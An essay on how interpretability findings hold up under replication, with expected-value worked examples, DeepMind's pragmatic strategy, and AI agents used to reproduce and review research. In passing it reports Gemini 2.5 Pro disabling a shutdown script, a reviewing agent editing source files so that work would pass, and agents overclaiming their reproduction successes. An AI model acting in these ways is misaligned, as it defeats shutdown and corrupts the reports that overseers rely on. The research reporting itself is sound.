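In one original experiment from 2023, ChatGPT invented 55% of the references in the literature reviews it wrote. Recent models rarely do this. Most of the findings that no longer hold described similar failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long text. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted longer. For example, models still tend to favour their own writing when judging text, and this effect has become stronger. Turner (2026) remarks in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the study's own results would probably have been out of date after months of peer review.

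The 44% figure does not mean that 44% of interpretability methods will fail. Most of the expired findings were probably true when researchers published them, and the models then improved. Guided Backpropagation and CCS, by contrast, had problems from the start. The 50 findings are also famous, and developers may have trained later models to avoid those failures. Developers have much less reason to change how a model represents the tense of a verb.

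The base rate probably understates how often an interpretability effect will appear again, and overstates how often its interpretation is right. Probes, CCS and steering kept producing roughly the reported average effects on several models. Most failures were in the explanation or the comparison with something simpler, and Queen and Zou did not set out to test either. Their figures are a better guide for claims about how current models behave, such as the claim that a particular model hides its reasons when monitored. A forecaster could reasonably start by assuming that such an effect will shrink considerably within two years.

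### The missing test for interpretability

No published study appears to have asked researchers or AI models to forecast replications of interpretability results and then scored the forecasts against new experiments. TASTE is closest in subject because its proposals concern AI safety, but it doesn't include outcomes. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas and compared their benchmark scores, which don't show whether the explanation for a result was right. Accuracy on either task might carry over to interpretability, but nobody has measured this.

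If forecasters were right 73% of the time, as the replication markets were, a direct test with 40 claims would be enough to distinguish them fairly reliably from random guessing. A rule that always predicts the more common outcome is harder to beat. If 70% of the claims failed, always predicting failure would be right 70% of the time, and 40 claims could not distinguish that rule from skilled forecasters who were right 73% of the time. The test would therefore need a reasonable number of methods that survive, and it should collect probabilities, which can show skill even when yes-or-no answers do not.

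The experiments would also have to be new. Current language models have been trained on text about the failure of CCS and the random-network tests of saliency maps, so a correct answer about those cases might only show recall. Human experts have the same problem and are also prone to hindsight bias.

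## Deciding how much to invest before the answer is known

Whether a 60% chance that a method will survive replication is good enough depends on the resources a project needs and the benefits it would bring. A forecast or a check is worth doing only if its result could change the decision.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team is considering a year-long project that relies on a new interpretability method. The project takes 100 units of effort. It yields a benefit worth 250 units if the method's claim survives replication, and nothing otherwise. The team estimates a 40% chance that the claim will survive. Investing before finding out has an expected gain of 0.4 × 250 − 100 = 0, so on average the project is no better than doing nothing.

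Now suppose there is a check that 90% of sound methods and 40% of unsound methods pass. Among 100 methods like this one, the results would be:

| Result | Sound | Unsound | Total | Chance of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 36 | 24 | 60 | 60% |
| Fail | 4 | 36 | 40 | 10% |

If the method passes the check, the expected gain from continuing is 0.6 × 250 − 100 = 50. If it fails, the expected gain is 0.1 × 250 − 100 = −75, so the team drops the method and gains nothing. The method passes 60% of the time, so the average gain is 0.6 × 50 = 30. If the check costs 5, the team gains 25 on average by checking first.

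Nobody has measured these pass rates for real interpretability checks, and the value of a check depends heavily on them. If 80% of unsound methods passed instead of 40%, the check would be worth only 6, barely more than the resources it uses. A forecaster can replace a check, and one who was right about 73% of sound methods and 73% of unsound ones would be worth about 28. That is roughly the accuracy of the replication markets, but they didn't have to judge interpretations.

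#### Overlapping checks

Suppose the method passes, and the team considers a second check with the same pass rates and cost. If the two checks are independent, passing both raises the chance from 60% to 77%, and running the second check raises the expected gain from 50 to 60.

Real checks overlap, because a flaw that escapes one can easily escape another. Suppose that, among methods that passed the first check, 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the unsound ones also pass the second. Passing both then raises the chance that a method is sound to only 67%, and the expected gain rises from 50 to 52.5. A team that wrongly assumed the checks were independent would put that chance at 77%. The invented difficulty classifier was an extreme case of overlap, because all its replications drew on the same archive.

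#### When dropping a sound method is costly

If one team drops a sound method, other teams will probably continue with it. If a major funder drops it, the whole line of work may end. Let L be the extra loss from dropping a sound method. Investing is then the better choice whenever the chance p that the method is sound satisfies:

p > 100 / (250 + L)

With L = 0, the threshold is 40%. The check wrongly rejects 4 methods in 100, so its value is 30 − 0.04L. When L reaches 625, the check's value equals its cost, and the funder does just as well by investing without it. When L exceeds 750, the threshold falls below 10%, and the funder should invest even after a failed check. The early rejection of single neurons may turn out to have been a mistake with a large L.

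### Marks's rule

Researchers also use rules of thumb that need no probabilities. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning on behaviour that is easy to elicit and detect. For example, developers who can recognise flattery in a model's replies can train the model on better replies or penalise the bad ones.

Interpretability has a better chance when something blocks this approach, and sometimes the obstacle is the data. For example, if every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Marks and colleagues built a similar problem from short biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They identified the concepts the classifier relied on, removed those related to gender,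 and got an accurate classifier of professions without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

In other cases, people can't judge the behaviour. For example, a model may internally represent that its code cheats on a test in a way too subtle for reviewers to notice. Marks adds that even then, it is usually worth trying to get better data or reviewers first.

The rule takes minutes to apply, but it only helps predict whether a method would be useful if it worked. CCS would have passed easily, since it was meant to answer questions for which nobody has labels. The rule also leaves out running costs, which are a large part of the case for probes like Google's.

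### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer nearly all of a network. The team now prefers work that it can test on current models and that bears on concrete safety goals (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, each project should have a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It should also have a proxy task, something researchers can measure today that should track progress towards the goal. The team regrets not working this way on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

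The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

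For exploratory work, the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. It recommends at most one extension, also of fixed length. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, close to the time the check takes in the worked example.

Lindsey's group at Anthropic works more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final test. One of its projects began with a vague question about what a chat model's "Assistant" character is, and continued for a month or two before the researchers found a direction whose effects they could test. The DeepMind team thinks this approach suits a group with excellent research taste and early access to new models, where there is more to discover.

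#### Problems with proxy tasks

A method can do well on a proxy task without helping with the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that flags only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for gaps between the proxy and the goal, but *Balancing rigor and utility* objects that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

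A proxy task can also be too easy or too hard to show any difference between methods. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman recommends calculating two scores before testing anyone. One is the best score possible without seeing the evidence in each case, and the other is the score of an ideal reasoner who uses all of it. Suppose 90% of the models in an audit are clean, so an auditor who always answers "clean" is right 90% of the time. If the ideal reasoner would be right 92% of the time, no explanation can raise accuracy more than two points above that baseline, and a disappointing result is weak evidence against the method.

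Hullman argues that changing the explanation usually can't raise this upper limit, because explanations only rearrange information already in the model's inputs and outputs. The argument would not hold for an auditor who saw only a model's behaviour and then gained access to activations that revealed something the behaviour didn't, which is the kind of case Marks's rule favours.

### The case for patience

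In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends the older aim of full understanding. Gao compares pursuing that aim to using a debugger instead of printing a few values from a faulty program and guessing at the cause. Future AI systems may also differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a safety technique works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

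Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. A well-known 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trains its models from scratch to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models are equally simple. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

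A commenter on the post suggests calling a research direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Another doubts that anyone can fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. This second commenter also finds it hard to see how aiming only for more reliable answers to particular questions differs from the pragmatic approach.

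The two sides disagree about how much a sound method would return. In the worked example, if the return were 1,000 instead of 250, the threshold for investing would be 10%. A failed check leaves the chance that the method is sound at exactly 10%, so it would no longer be a reason to stop. People who expect an enormous return can therefore reasonably ignore failures that would persuade others to give up. But this argument could justify continuing almost anything, since nobody can measure the return in advance.

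A better argument for patience is that a sound method may lose to a well-developed rival because it is still immature. If only 50% of sound methods passed, compared with 40% of unsound ones, the check in the example would be worth 6 instead of 30. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly objects that comparing methods with ones that ignore a model's internals selects for beating those alternatives rather than for producing understanding. This is a good reason to give a new method time before judging its usefulness, but not to excuse one that gives the same answer for a random network as for a trained one.

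The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But the team thinks researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

### Replication by AI agents

AI agents could make some checks cheap. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 machine learning papers. The best agent in each category reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. An attempt cost about $12 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost about $66. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents may already do better.

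A failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper when agents fail this often. In 76 of the 400 planned runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the published number, and Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the agent, chance or the paper. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but an automated auditor confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 successes when it had 10, and another claimed 19 when it had 27.

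In a much larger effort in summer 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23%, and reproduced 266 papers in full. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's verdict is not enough to settle a claim.

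In the worked example, cutting the cost of the first check from 5 to zero raises the expected gain only from 25 to 30. Cheaper labour makes a larger proportional difference to follow-up checks. If the overlapping second check were free, the gain it adds after costs would triple from 2.5 to 7.5. Its results would still overlap with those of the first, especially if the same agent ran both checks and repeated its mistakes.

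Reproducing the original numbers is also the wrong test for many interpretability methods. An agent that only reran the CCS paper's experiments, without adding a distracting word or comparing against a random probe, would have concluded that the paper replicated.

### Agents as reviewers of interpretability research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent to evaluate research. Besides rerunning code, it checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, tries to replicate the findings and tests whether they extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion without enough evidence.

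In one case, an AI researcher claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, the reviewing agent got a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66 because the original code used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed restriction.

Missing packages and small coding errors counted as failures, and work failed if any of the reviewing agent's three runs did, so the high failure rates don't mean that 90% of the findings were false. If nearly everything fails a test, a failure also does little to distinguish sound methods from unsound ones. The agent's list of specific problems is more useful. It included 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, plus 51 that they had missed. The agent usually took less than 30 minutes on AI-generated work and about an hour on human work, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. When it couldn't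 run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

Early versions of the reviewing agent sometimes edited the source files so that the work would pass, even though their instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted the agent's access to the files and tracked any changes.

Agents can also run the right test and misread the result. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse autoencoder feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 92.9 for how selectively its chosen features responded to the concept, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best agent score for steering the model with the chosen feature was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Part of that gap may come from steering strength, which the researchers set differently for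 the two groups, but the agents also often misinterpreted their own measurements.

#### How these evaluations can mislead

Researchers often test an interpretability agent by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published study. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to six known circuits, including the one for "Mary and John" sentences. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, seemed competitive with human experts, but the test had several faults.

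The published answers were not always right. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous word, but across 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks. The test also didn't measure how the agent reached its answer. A simpler system that was given one fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well.

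Claude also remembered some of the answers. When asked directly, it listed the components of the "Mary and John" circuit and their roles without running any experiments, although it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the test. To find out how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed more and more scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply, so Claude's success depended at least partly on the evidence and not only on memory.

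One proposed test doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21 across five tasks, and random groupings scored −0.28 to −0.18. The agent's groupings averaged −0.13 to 0.07, so they captured some real structure but usually less than the experts' did. The test doesn't check whether the description of each group is correct.

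### A staged order of checks

A team can limit the time it spends on a method that fails to replicate by running the quickest checks first and deciding beforehand what result would make it stop. The times below are rough estimates for a method with public code.

| Stage | What to do | Time | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the claim | Write down the claim, its intended use and a result that would count against it | An hour | Nobody can name such a result, or ordinary training would solve the problem |
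| 2. Read the evidence | Look for other answers that fit the formulas, and for simple rivals in the paper's own results | A day | Another answer fits equally well and nothing else supports the claim |
| 3. Randomise | Try random networks, labels, probes or vectors, and examine individual inputs | Two days | Random versions do about as well, or the effect reverses too often for the intended use |
| 4. Mislead the method | Plant a distractor, negate statements or match the groups on length | A week | The method follows the distraction |
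| 5. Compare on a real task | Test it against a good prompt, a reader of the text and a plain probe | Two weeks, with one extension | A simpler method does as well for the same cost or less |
| 6. Replicate elsewhere | Ask another team to use new models and data | Several weeks | The part of the claim that the project needs does not hold |

The best order for the checks depends on how much work each one takes and how often it ends a project. Suppose one check takes 1 day and stops 20% of projects, while another takes 5 days and stops 40%. Starting with the shorter check takes 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 days on average, and starting with the longer one takes 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6 days. The team should therefore start with the check that takes the fewest days per project stopped.

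Delay also makes a check less valuable. In the worked example, a failed check leaves a 10% chance of a return of 250, or an expected return of 25. At the start, this is far less than the 100 the team still has to invest, so it should stop. Once the team has invested 75, the remaining 25 equals the expected return, so a failed check no longer gives it a reason to stop.

These rules apply to clear results. A borderline failure should lower the estimated chance of survival, and the team should stop only if that chance falls below the threshold for the remaining investment. Otherwise, a long series of strict checks would reject too many sound methods.

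When a claim fails, the team should stop work only on that claim. To pursue a narrower claim, such as that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery rather than classification, the team should go back to stage 1 and make a new forecast. If an immature method fails only at stage 5, the team can set a date to repeat the comparison and keep one person working on the method until then.

Agents can already do much of the work in stages 3 and 4, as long as a person reads the logs as well as the final report. The team can test the agent by planting a flaw in one of the methods it is given. The flaw should be new, because the agent may remember the flaws in published methods.
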